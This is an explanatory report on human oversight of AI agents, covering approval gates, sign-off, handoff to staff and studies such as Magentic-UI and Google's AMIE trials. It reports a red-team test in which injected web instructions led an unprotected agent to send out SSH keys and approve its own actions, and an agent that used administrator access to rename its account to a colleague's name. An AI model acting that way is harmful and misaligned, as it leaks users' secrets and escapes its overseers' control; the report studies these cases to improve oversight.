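# Human oversight of AI agents: copilot designs, handoff to staff, and how well human review works

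## What it means to keep a person in the loop

Human oversight of an automated system means that people monitor it, check its results, intervene while it runs or overrule it. Engineers studied oversight of aircraft and undersea vehicles decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. It matters again because companies now let AI systems take actions, so a mistake can delete a file or send a wrong payment rather than just produce a wrong sentence. The usual remedy is to keep a "human in the loop", and the EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

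Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "in the loop" to three fields, each of which gives the person a different job. In aviation, the person is a user who has to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it is someone who authorises a grave act, and in machine learning, it is someone whose corrections are used to train the system further. A person who labels training data is therefore in the loop in the machine learning sense, but may never have stopped a bad action.

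### What an agent does between instruction and result

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal someone set. A tool is any software the system can operate, such as a database search or a payment function. The system is built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that produces text in response to text. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reserves the term "agent" for systems in which the model controls the work, which excludes chatbots that only answer questions. In an agent, the model picks the tools, recognises when the job is complete and, if something fails, can halt and return control to the user.

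A shop might have an AI support agent that can look up orders, write replies and issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The software around the model gives it the shop's policy, a list of tools and the customer's message. The model outputs a request to run one of the tools, such as an order search under the customer's email address. The software runs the search, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The model might then request the details of one order, and in the next round request a £40 refund. Once the payment tool confirms the refund, the model writes the customer a reply and the chain ends. Nobody wrote this sequence of steps in advance, and it would be different for another complaint.

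*τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for conversational agents, includes a written policy for a retail agent of this kind. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026), which uses the same test, gives the length of the retail policy as 1,158 words and the number of tools as 15. The agent must first identify the customer by email or by name and zip code. Before it cancels, modifies, returns or exchanges anything, it must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. That yes shows that the customer wants a refund but doesn't establish whether the shop owes it.

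### Before, during or after

A person on the shop's side can enter this chain at three points.

A person *in the loop* decides whether an action goes ahead before it takes effect. For example, an agent prepares a refund, and the software holds it until a member of staff approves or refuses it. This hold is called an approval gate. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* builds one around a tool that cancels orders. The model can still propose a cancellation, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it. When the AI drafts a whole piece of work, such as a long reply to a complaint, and a responsible person reads, edits and releases it, the step is usually called sign-off. Approval gates and sign-off are both copilot designs, in which the AI proposes and a person decides before anything takes effect.

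Someone *on the loop* watches while the agent issues refunds by itself and can stop it, so a refund goes through unless that person steps in. Someone who checks *afterwards* reviews yesterday's refunds this morning, when the company has to recover any money refunded by mistake. How much the delay matters depends on the action. When the agent in the retail test cancels an order, a refund to a gift card arrives immediately, but other refunds take five to seven business days, so a check the next morning might still be in time for some of those.

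These distinctions go back at least to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It set out a ten-level scale of automation, from the person doing everything at level one to the machine doing everything at level ten. The three roles correspond to levels five to seven. At level five the computer carries out an action if the person approves it, at level six it announces the action in time for the person to stop it, and at level seven it does the job and then reports what it did. Five years later, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the drawback of the watching role. It identified a growing class of jobs in which operators had very high responsibility "and very little to do".

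The scale that writers on AI agents now tend to cite is more recent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by what is left for the user to do:

- An *operator* plans and drives the work, and the agent helps when asked. It may suggest actions but does not carry them out without approval.
- A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
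- A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences to an agent that leads, and may have no direct means of taking over.
- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential.
- An *observer* can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

| Where the person stands | With the support agent | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues |
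|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action (in the loop) | Staff allow or refuse each refund | Level 5 | Closest to operator; approver if only some refunds need a decision |
| During the work (on the loop) | A supervisor watches and can halt the agent | Level 6 | Closest to observer |
| Afterwards | Staff go through yesterday's refunds | Level 7 | Observer, reading the logs |

The fit is loose, because Sheridan and Verplank's level six includes notifying the person of each action, and a supervisor watching a fast-moving screen may not really get that notice. The role names can also mislead. "Approver" is the second-highest level of autonomy, where the agent does nearly all of the work unasked, though the name suggests someone who approves everything. "Consultant" is more confusing, because on another scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, the consultant is the AI, and it acts only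 when a person calls on it. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In a shop that is the customer, but the person who ought to be checking refunds is an employee, so their scheme suits customer service less well than it suits a programmer supervising his or her own agent.

Their main claim still holds. How much an agent does alone is a design decision, separate from how capable it is. They illustrate this by taking one agent, with the same tools and research question, through all five levels. The shop could likewise use the same support agent and require a person's approval for every refund or for none. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five roles and calls for more rigorous governance as autonomy rises.

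Some oversight happens before the agent does anything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they set limits in advance and planned jointly with the agent, as well as monitoring it and reviewing the result. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, so the findings describe well-equipped enthusiasts, but they still show that oversight can involve more than pressing "approve".

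### From one suggestion to a chain of actions

The copilot label came into software through tools for programmers. By January 2019, the makers of Kite, a program that completed lines of code, were advertising it as "the AI co-pilot for Python programmers", according to TechCentral.ie's *Python code completion gets machine learning assist* (2019). GitHub Copilot made the word common. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service for storing and sharing code, launched it as a technical preview on June 29, 2021. GitHub (2021) called it an "AI pair programmer" that suggested whole lines or entire functions as the programmer typed.

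Reviewing a code autocompletion takes little effort. A few lines appear at the cursor, and the programmer accepts them or keeps typing. The suggestion has no effect until the programmer accepts it, and a bad one takes only a moment to read. Dhanorkar and colleagues do not count this kind of autocompletion as an agent.

In early 2025 GitHub (2025) described an "agent mode" in which the tool itself searched a project for relevant material, edited files, checked them for errors and, with the user's permission, ran terminal commands (typed instructions to the computer, which can do anything from listing files to deleting them). In a test for Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), an agent on default settings stopped for approval nine times in one early trial and 13 times in another. To avoid these interruptions, users of the preview could choose a mode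 called Autopilot, in which, according to GitHub (2026), agents "approve their own actions".

Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, part of the same code editor's documentation, now lists three permission levels for Copilot sessions. At one level, the user must approve every action that their settings do not already allow. At another, a second language model evaluates each action, and the user is asked only about those it does not approve. This second model is an automated checker, meaning a model or program that allows, blocks or flags an agent's actions in place of a human reviewer. The documentation warns that it can make mistakes. At the remaining level, Copilot acts without asking for approval. Whether Copilot runs as a copilot design therefore depends on the selected permission level.

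An agent changes the number of prompts a reviewer sees, and it can also make early mistakes that don't show at the approval gate. Suppose the kettle customer has two orders for kettles, and the agent opens the wrong one at its second step. Every later step is correct for that order. The approval gate shows a £40 refund, an order number and the reason "arrived damaged", all of which look fine. To find the error, the reviewer has to go back to the search, which he or she was never asked to approve. This is why Dhanorkar and colleagues stress that people overseeing agents have to assess the actions as well as the output. Review gets harder as the number of steps grows. If each of ten steps is right 98 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chain is right only about 82 percent of the time. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents generate these intermediate steps faster than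 people can meaningfully review them.

### How to score a reviewer

In a hypothetical example, the support agent proposes 1,000 refunds in a day, and 50 of them are wrong. A staff member reviews all 1,000 and stops 40 of the wrong refunds and 19 of the good ones.

The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful items that the reviewer stops, here 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that the reviewer stops, here 19 out of 950, or 2 percent. The other ten wrong refunds go out, and 19 customers wait for money the shop owes them.

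The catch rate and the false alarm rate mean little on their own. A reviewer who refuses every refund has a catch rate of 100 percent, but also a false alarm rate of 100 percent. If 50 of 1,000 refunds should be refused, a reviewer who approves them all unread is 95 percent accurate but catches none of the 50. Both rates can also be measured for an automated checker, which allows a comparison with a person on the same refunds.

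In one of the ten misses, the order record open on the reviewer's screen showed that the shop had already refunded the customer the week before, but the reviewer still accepted the agent's proposal. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong.

Suppose instead that each half of the day has 25 wrong refunds, and the reviewer stops 22 before lunch and 18 after it. The catch rate falls from 88 percent to 72. If the drop in attention comes from the long run of routine requests, it is called approval fatigue. Fatigue can occur alongside deference to the machine, but a fresh reviewer may also defer. Of the two problems, fatigue is the more direct reason to use fewer approval gates. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns customers in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every action to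 a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals" and that sending none leaves the agent's autonomy without limits. It recommends pausing only for high-risk operations.

### Escalation and handoff

With fewer gates, something has to determine when a person comes in. This decision is called escalation, and it can come from the agent, a monitor, a customer who asks for a person, or a staff member who notices trouble. In the handoff that follows, the case passes from the agent to a staff member, along with its history and the authority to finish it.

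Even in a test shop, it isn't simple to decide when an agent should transfer a customer to a person or what information it should pass on. The *τ²-Bench* policy permits a transfer only when the request falls outside what the agent can do. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* summarises the transfer tool's description as also permitting one when the customer explicitly asks for a human. The two rules therefore conflict when a customer wants a person to handle an ordinary return. The tool's only input is a text summary of the issue, so if the summary leaves out that the agent opened the wrong order, the employee who takes over starts from the same mistake.

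In this report, "handoff" always means a transfer from an agent to staff. Some writers use the word for the reverse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies it to AI companies delegating their own research, and increasingly the review of that research, from people to agents. That process would be complete once no human remained in the loop. Programmers also use the word when one agent passes a task to another, as in BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*.

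### Four positions and what divides them

Some people think a person should approve what an agent does before it takes effect, because that is the last point at which a mistake can be corrected without consequences. Others think agents should handle routine cases alone and pass the hard ones to staff, whose time is better spent on them. A third group would leave most approvals to automated checkers and involve a person only when a checker cannot decide. Critics of all three views, including Mitchell and colleagues, argue that a reviewer provides oversight only if they have the knowledge, time and attention to find what is wrong.

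Some of this is a dispute about values, such as who should answer for a bad refund, but most of it depends on four questions of fact. Do reviewers catch the errors in the work they check? Can review keep up with the amount of work agents produce? Does a better-designed screen or job make reviewers more accurate? And do agents hand over the right cases, early enough for staff to act on them?

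## The case for having a person approve what the agent does

When a shop requires an employee to approve every refund, customers wait for a decision that is almost always yes. Defenders of this arrangement think the wait is worthwhile because the employee knows things the agent doesn't, is accountable for the result, and can stop an action that can't be undone.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) argues for having a person approve what an agent does and describes an experimental agent built around that idea. It makes two claims. The first is that the agents of 2025 did worse than people at browsing the web, developing software and supporting customers, but could still be productive with a person's help. The second is that more capable and reliable agents will still need people to preserve human agency, settle unforeseen ambiguities and help the agents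 adapt as the world changes. The first claim weakens as models improve, so the long-term case depends on the second.

An agent can lack information that only the user has. If someone asks for a Surface laptop charger, Amazon is a reasonable place to look, but the user may know that only Microsoft's site sells the official one. An employee who asks an agent to book tomorrow's shuttle to work has a usual pick-up point and perhaps a preferred seat. Even a more capable model would have to ask about these details, though it could ask better questions.

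In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google (2025) argue that a doctor should be accountable for the work of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system that interviews patients by text and proposes diagnoses. They note that regulators reserve individual diagnoses and treatment plans for licensed professionals. Doctors already take similar responsibility for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients with considerable independence. The case for accountability would hold even if AMIE diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors, because a patient harmed by a bad decision needs someone who had the authority to make it and can answer for it.

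Approval also matters because some actions cannot be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not change the account name back, and a restored agent can repeat a payment it has already made. An administrator asked to approve the renaming would probably have refused immediately.

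Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, make the broadest case for human control in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, so developers should not build agents that operate entirely without it. This supports keeping some human control but leaves open whether a person should approve each action, the plan behind it or the finished work.

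### Six ways to divide the decision

Copilot designs differ mainly in how much the agent has done by the time a person decides.

| Design | What the person sees | What the person can change | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | A draft reply or a few lines of code | All of it | Nothing takes effect, and the person does the work |
| Plan editing | The steps the agent intends to take | The steps and their wording | The agent does not start, and can write another plan |
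| Approval gate | One proposed action | Often nothing beyond yes or no | The action does not run, and the designer decides what comes next |
| Live takeover | The agent's actions as they happen | Anything on the shared screen | The person pauses the agent and does the step |
| Check of the final answer | The result and a record of how the agent got there | The answer, through follow-up requests | The agent tries again, but its earlier actions stand |
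| Sign-off | A complete draft with the evidence behind it | Any part of the draft | The draft stays unreleased, and the responsible person follows up |

Magentic-UI combines most of these in one open-source program. The user types a task, and a lead agent called the Orchestrator divides it among other agents that browse the web, write and run code, or handle files. One half of the screen shows their progress in text, and the other half shows the browser they control. The Orchestrator can also assign a step to the user.

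### Before the work starts

When an agent only makes suggestions, a person still decides what to do and does it. A support worker who receives a draft reply to the kettle complaint can send it, rewrite it or ignore it, and a worker who ignores it loses only the time spent reading it. But the worker has to handle every message, which limits how much time the software can save.

With plan editing, the person reviews what the agent intends to do. Magentic-UI's Orchestrator first asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan in plain English. If the user wants a spreadsheet of recent papers on computer-using agents, for example, the plan has two steps, finding the papers and then creating the file. The user can edit the steps on the screen, ask for changes in a message or request a new plan. The agents start only after the user accepts the plan.

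Mozannar and colleagues expect this to save effort later, because a task can run for hours and a misunderstanding is much easier to correct beforehand. A study of failed runs by Wang and colleagues gives some support for early checks. In 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions, the original mistake typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 56 of the runs, the mistake was in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated after a restart. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, and a person reading the plan might not have spotted these mistakes.

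Approving a plan also doesn't give the user control over every action. Magentic-UI's agents can take several actions within one step, and Mozannar and colleagues often found them doing more than the step described. Suppose the shop's agent proposes to find the order, confirm the damage and refund the customer. An employee could reasonably accept that plan, but the agent could still open the wrong kettle order during the first step. The Orchestrator needs the user's approval if it replaces a plan that no longer works, but the other agents can change course within a step without asking.

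More detailed plans would narrow this gap, but they take longer to read. The researchers considered writing plans as computer programs, which could express almost anything, but chose plain English because users can follow it. As a result, a Magentic-UI plan is a sequence that cannot branch or run two steps at once.

### While the agent works

Magentic-UI's approval gate sorts actions by whether the user could undo them. Developers label each type of action in advance. Scrolling a page can always be undone, so it runs without approval, but the user has to approve every file upload because uploads can't be undone. Clicking a button could be either, because one button opens a menu and another buys a plane ticket. In these cases, a language model looks at the proposed action and decides whether to ask the user.

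So whether the user is asked to approve the actions that are hardest to classify depends on an automated checker. If the checker wrongly treats a purchase as harmless, the user never sees a request for approval. Users who don't want to rely on the checker can require approval for every action. They can also list the websites the agent may visit freely. For any other site, the request for approval gives the exact address, the page title and the agent's reason for going there.

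The answer to an approval request is yes or no, although four of the 12 people in an early trial wanted a third option. In the shop, if an employee refuses the £40 refund without giving a reason, the agent might offer a £40 gift card instead, even though the problem is that it opened the wrong order. Anyone who builds an approval gate has to decide whether a refusal ends the task, sends the agent back to its plan or passes the case to the employee.

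Microsoft's team tested the approval gate together with the system's other protections in 24 hostile scenarios. Some used fake browser updates, and others used prompt injection, in which a web page contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. None of the attacks worked on the default settings. When the team disabled the protections in an experimental version, injected instructions got the agent to send out private SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and to log into its own control page and approve its own actions.

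This is good evidence that an unprotected agent is dangerous, but weaker evidence for human approval. The default settings also ran the agents in sealed-off containers and gave them a browser without the user's passwords. According to the researchers, those measures would have prevented a leak even if the user had approved the risky action. The test did not measure how often real users would have refused.

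Live takeover lets a person act without waiting for a request from the agent. Magentic-UI animates the agent's upcoming clicks in the browser, and the user can pause it at any moment. The user can then fix something in the same browser and let the agent continue, and the interface reminds them to tell the agent what has changed. An employee who saw the shop's agent open the wrong order could switch to the right one before the agent made a refund request. An approval gate would not allow this, but takeover only works if someone is watching at the right moment.

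The Orchestrator can also ask the user for help, for instance with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Its instructions are to try the other agents first and to interrupt the user only if those agents fail. Mozannar and colleagues based this rule on informal testing because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile.

Researchers estimated how much a user's help improves Magentic-UI's accuracy by having a second language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. Working alone, Magentic-UI answered 30.3 percent of the questions correctly. It answered 51.9 percent correctly when the simulated user had notes on how to solve each question, although it asked for help on only 10 percent of them. When the simulated user had no notes but ran on a stronger model, the score was 42.6 percent.

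The gain with real users could be smaller than these figures, which the researchers call a lower bound because real users can step in whenever they like and not only when the system asks. On the 18 percent of questions where the system had no final answer, the simulated user with notes supplied one, so part of the gain came from the helper doing the task. A real user may also know less than the notes contained, or be busy with something else. The experiment supports the claim that a little outside knowledge can greatly improve an agent's work, but it did not test whether a person notices when the agent is wrong.

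### After the work is finished

When the agents finish, Magentic-UI shows an answer and any files they made. The user can open each step to see its actions and screenshots, or ask a follow-up question. If the question requires more work, the system writes a new plan for the user to accept.

Reading the record of what an agent did may be all the control a user needs for research tasks, since a wrong answer does no harm until someone relies on it. It is much less suitable for refunds. It also takes skill and patience. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants missed small but consequential errors.

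Sign-off also comes at the end, but the agent's work has no effect until a responsible person releases it. The agent can therefore work at full speed without a person present, as long as everything it does before sign-off is harmless.

### Sign-off in guardrailed AMIE

Google built a version of AMIE, called guardrailed AMIE, to meet that condition. It interviews a patient by text but may not give individual medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis for that patient or a recommendation for their treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle.

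AMIE interviews the patient in three phases. It first collects the patient's symptoms and history. It then forms a list of possible diagnoses, which it doesn't show the patient, and asks questions to tell them apart. Finally, it summarises what the patient has said, invites corrections and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

Patients want to know what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may tell them. In addition to instructing the model, the researchers therefore used an automated checker, called the guardrail agent. It checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice, with up to three attempts per reply. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE acknowledged the worry and said it could not discuss specific possibilities.

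After the interview, another part of the system writes a SOAP note, a standard medical note with four sections: what the patient reports ("subjective"), measurements and examination findings ("objective"), the likely diagnoses ("assessment"), and the next steps ("plan"). The system also drafts a message to the patient.

The physician reviews all this in a web page called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with the help of 10 outpatient doctors. The page shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The transcript lets the physician check the note against the patient's own words. The physician can edit the message and every section of the note, and then either releases the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. In the kettle case, the equivalent would be a screen that showed the refund request next to the customer's message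 and both kettle orders.

The physician can do this hours after the interview. By contrast, Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chatbot from the health company Alan, where a doctor has to rate each reply within 15 minutes. A service like that can only take as many patients as the doctors on duty can follow.

### The 60-scenario simulation

To test the arrangement, the researchers hired actors to play patients in 60 invented cases. Each actor went through the same case three times: with AMIE, a primary care physician with only a few years of independent practice, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two human control groups had 20 clinicians each, who followed the same rule against individual advice as AMIE and wrote the same kind of note and message. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had done the interview, and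 another group of physicians rated the results.

| | AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Patient message released, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

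AMIE did best on most measures, and the reviewing physicians preferred working with its notes. Vedadi and colleagues estimate that reviewing an AMIE case took a physician about 40 percent less time than conducting a whole consultation by text, but they took the consultation times from an earlier AMIE study. In this experiment, AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than those of the human groups, probably because its notes were longer. Reviewers also said the work was mentally demanding.

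The results for the review itself are less encouraging. The physicians' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. Independent raters judged the physician's decision correct in only half of the AMIE cases, and thought the message lacked appropriate edits in 43.3 percent of them. The edits did improve some things, such as the recommended follow-up. Invented or misremembered details appeared in 12.5 percent of AMIE's notes, about as often as in the human groups' notes, and the researchers found that reviewers consistently corrected them.

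Several things could explain the drop. The reviewers had no training in this kind of work and could not simply ask the patient another question. They also sometimes edited for purposes the raters may not have had in mind, such as billing. AMIE's diagnoses were usually good already, so changes had more room to make them worse. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that part of the drop could be regression towards the mean (the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones). They conclude that oversight did not reliably improve the combined result.

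*Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, a separate account for Google by Stutz and Harris (2025), warns against reading the study as proof that AMIE is better than clinicians. The researchers designed the workflow around an AI system, and the clinicians had never practised taking a history while withholding their opinion. Actors played the patients, and the cases do not represent those in an ordinary clinic. Only one rater judged whether each interview contained individual advice, although raters had often disagreed about that in earlier work. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study.

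The simulation therefore gives mixed support for requiring a person's approval. It shows that an agent can do most of the preparation and leave the regulated decision to a licensed doctor, which may be enough if the purpose of sign-off is accountability. It offers little evidence that sign-off improves the agent's decisions.

### A hundred real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports AMIE's first trial in a clinic, which used a different form of oversight. The researchers offered AMIE to patients who had booked urgent care appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients completed a text conversation with it up to five days before seeing a clinician.

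In this version, AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses without sign-off, presenting them as topics to discuss at the appointment. Supervision was on-the-loop, with one trained physician watching each conversation live on a shared screen. The physician had to interrupt if someone was at risk of harm, the conversation seriously distressed the patient, the physician saw a potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

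The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations. They spoke to patients three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

That is reassuring, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out uncommon dangers. Even if three in every 100 conversations needed stopping, a run of 100 without a stop would still happen about 5 percent of the time. The study also left out pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone the clinic's staff had already identified as needing emergency care. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. Because every conversation had a supervisor, Brodeur and colleagues could not compare the results with unsupervised use.

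The trial did not estimate how much physician time AMIE would save under lighter supervision, because a doctor was present throughout. The clinicians who later saw the patients were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported that they had not had a chance to read either. Some of the delay came from sending the documents by email instead of through the clinic's records system. A sign-off process under the same conditions would need a rule for drafts that nobody has read.

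### When software advises staff

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is a field study of 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and the workers decided what to send. With the assistant, they resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled workers gained only a little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

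These results support the claim that a person working with an AI system can get more done than a person working alone. The researchers did not count how many of the assistant's suggestions were wrong or how many of those the workers rejected, so there is no catch rate. The small decline among the best workers could have other causes, but it is a reason not to assume that expertise protects against bad advice.

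Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who rated the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

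Here the clinician makes the decision and the software reviews it, which reverses the usual roles. The study therefore measured how well AI Consult helps people correct their own errors. It doesn't show whether the same clinicians would catch an error by the AI. A clinician who followed every warning without thinking would do well as long as most warnings were right, but would also follow the wrong ones. Still, the clinician has examined the patient and formed an opinion before the warning appears, and can compare the warning with that opinion, unlike an employee who first sees the kettle case as a finished refund request.

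Many organisations that run agents already keep people closely involved. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems. In 68 percent of cases the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74 percent relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. The second figure covers evaluation of any kind, so it is not the share of systems that require a person's approval. Ten steps are few enough for someone to read, but even a low error rate per step adds up over that many.

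## The case for letting agents work alone and pass hard cases to staff

In the example of 1,000 refunds a day, 950 were correct, so staff who approve each one spend most of their time agreeing with the agent. At a minute per refund, that takes nearly 17 hours. If the agent settled the 950 alone and passed on the other 50, the shop could spend 20 minutes on each hard case for the same wages, which is enough time to read the whole conversation, ring the courier or work out an exception. The case for handoff is that most requests are routine, and staff are most useful in the few that need authority, judgement or sympathy.

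Most people who argue for this design run customer service or advise those who do. CX Today, a trade publication, would have AI answer questions about order status, payment dates and return policies. A person would quickly take over disputed charges, complaints, exceptions to policy and customers in financial difficulty. Ingka Group, which operates most Ikea stores, retrained many employees as interior design advisers and has a chatbot that can handle about 47 percent of enquiries, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*.

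Customers with simple problems benefit too, because they get an answer at midnight without waiting for someone to approve it. Staff also have to solve the cases handed to them, whereas with an approval step they review finished proposals, which are easy to approve without careful checking.

But this calculation holds only if the 50 cases that reach staff are the ones that need them. An approval gate gives a person some chance to catch a mistake the agent hasn't noticed. With handoff, nobody sees a mistaken refund before it is paid unless the agent flags the case. That may be acceptable for a £40 kettle but not for someone's savings, so the threshold for handoff should depend on how the cost of a mistake compares with the cost of staff time.

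### A refund dispute from start to finish

Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days. On day 34, a customer writes that her kettle was cracked when she opened the box. It was a wedding present, and she had only just unpacked it. The agent finds the order, reads the policy and tells her she is too late. She explains again, gets the same answer and asks to speak to a person.

Her case has three of the usual triggers for a handoff. She has asked for one, the agent has failed twice, and she wants something the agent isn't allowed to grant.

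| Trigger | Example in the shop | What can detect it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | "Can I talk to someone?" | A button or a language model | The agent keeps offering its own help |
| Low confidence | Two kettle orders fit the description | A confidence score or a second model | The agent is confident and wrong |
| Forbidden action | A refund after 30 days | A fixed rule in the refund tool | A permitted action can also do harm |
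| Value limit | A refund on a £600 coffee machine | A fixed rule | Several small refunds stay under the limit |
| Repeated failure | Two explanations and no progress | A counter | A change of topic resets the count |
| Signs of distress | The customer says she can't afford a replacement | A language model | Many people in trouble don't mention it |

The system then has to choose a queue. The kettle case should go to someone who can make exceptions to the returns policy, while a customer who doesn't recognise the order should go to the fraud team. A wrong choice leads to a second transfer and another wait. Urgency also matters, since a report of a stolen card shouldn't wait behind 30 late returns.

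Next, the employee needs to know what has happened. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent on a financial platform where staff get a fairly complete picture. Their screen shows the customer's current question, the relevant conversation and the reply the agent attempted. An evidence panel beside these shows up to 50 help articles that the search found and any business rules that matched the customer's situation. In the kettle case, the employee would see the customer's explanation, the order and its delivery date, the agent's refusal and the 30-day rule. Including the refusal lets the employee see what the agent has already told the customer.

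The employee also needs more power than the agent had, such as the authority to grant a late refund or send a replacement. An employee who can only read out the 30-day rule delays the customer without settling the dispute.

Meanwhile, the customer should get a message saying a person is taking over, roughly when they will reply, and whether to expect an email or a call. It should also tell her she won't have to repeat herself, if that is true. It shouldn't promise a refund, because the employee hasn't decided on one yet.

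Finally, the employee either closes the case or returns it to the agent to finish routine steps, such as sending a return label. If the case goes back, the employee's decision has to go with it as an instruction the agent can't override. Otherwise the agent may look up the order, see that it is day 34 and refuse again.

Closed cases can also help improve the system. On the platform that Wu and colleagues studied, staff use the same screen to mark which help article would have answered the question, or to flag that none exists. Engineers can then retrain the search, correct a rule or write the missing article. They test each change on past conversations before adopting it.

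### What happens without the history, or without staff

With the full history, an employee can read the kettle case in a couple of minutes and make a decision. If the handoff contains only the customer's name and the words "unhappy about refund", the employee asks for the order number, looks it up, notices the date and politely explains the 30-day rule. To the customer, the shop has now refused her and made her tell her story three times. The shop has paid for both the agent and the employee and still has an unsolved complaint.

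A summary can leave out the detail that matters, such as the wedding, so it is safer to send staff a short summary with the transcript and the order record attached.

Wu and colleagues don't explain what their system does when every employee is busy. A sensible rule would be to keep the case open and the disputed action blocked. The agent can give an honest estimate of the wait and ask for a phone number and a photograph of the crack, which will help the employee later. A long queue should not be a reason for the agent to decide the case itself, since it would then gain powers during staff shortages that the shop had deliberately withheld.

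Some cases should not simply wait until staff reply. The shop could decide in advance to accept any late return under £50 if staff have not replied within two days. A bank could let its agent freeze a card on its own, because a freeze is easy to reverse and stolen money may be hard to recover. When the danger is immediate and no such protective step exists, the bank has to keep a staffed phone line open.

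### Why fixed rules surround the model's judgement

A language model can recognise that "this is going nowhere" is a complaint, which a list of keywords would probably miss. But its judgement can change with the wording of a message, and a persistent customer may persuade it to do something it shouldn't. Ordinary code gives the same result every time, and an auditor can read it. Designers therefore often use the model to interpret the conversation and code to limit what the model can do.

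*Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes a system in which a language model assigns each message to one of seven topics, rewrites the question for the search and can signal that a handoff seems necessary. Code then checks that signal against the state of the conversation. If the conversation continues, the system searches the help articles while running business rules over the account details it has permission to read. The model then uses the results to answer, ask a clarifying question or hand off.

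After each turn, the code updates a stored record, which Wu and colleagues write in roughly this form:

M(t+1) = F(M(t), r, a, s)

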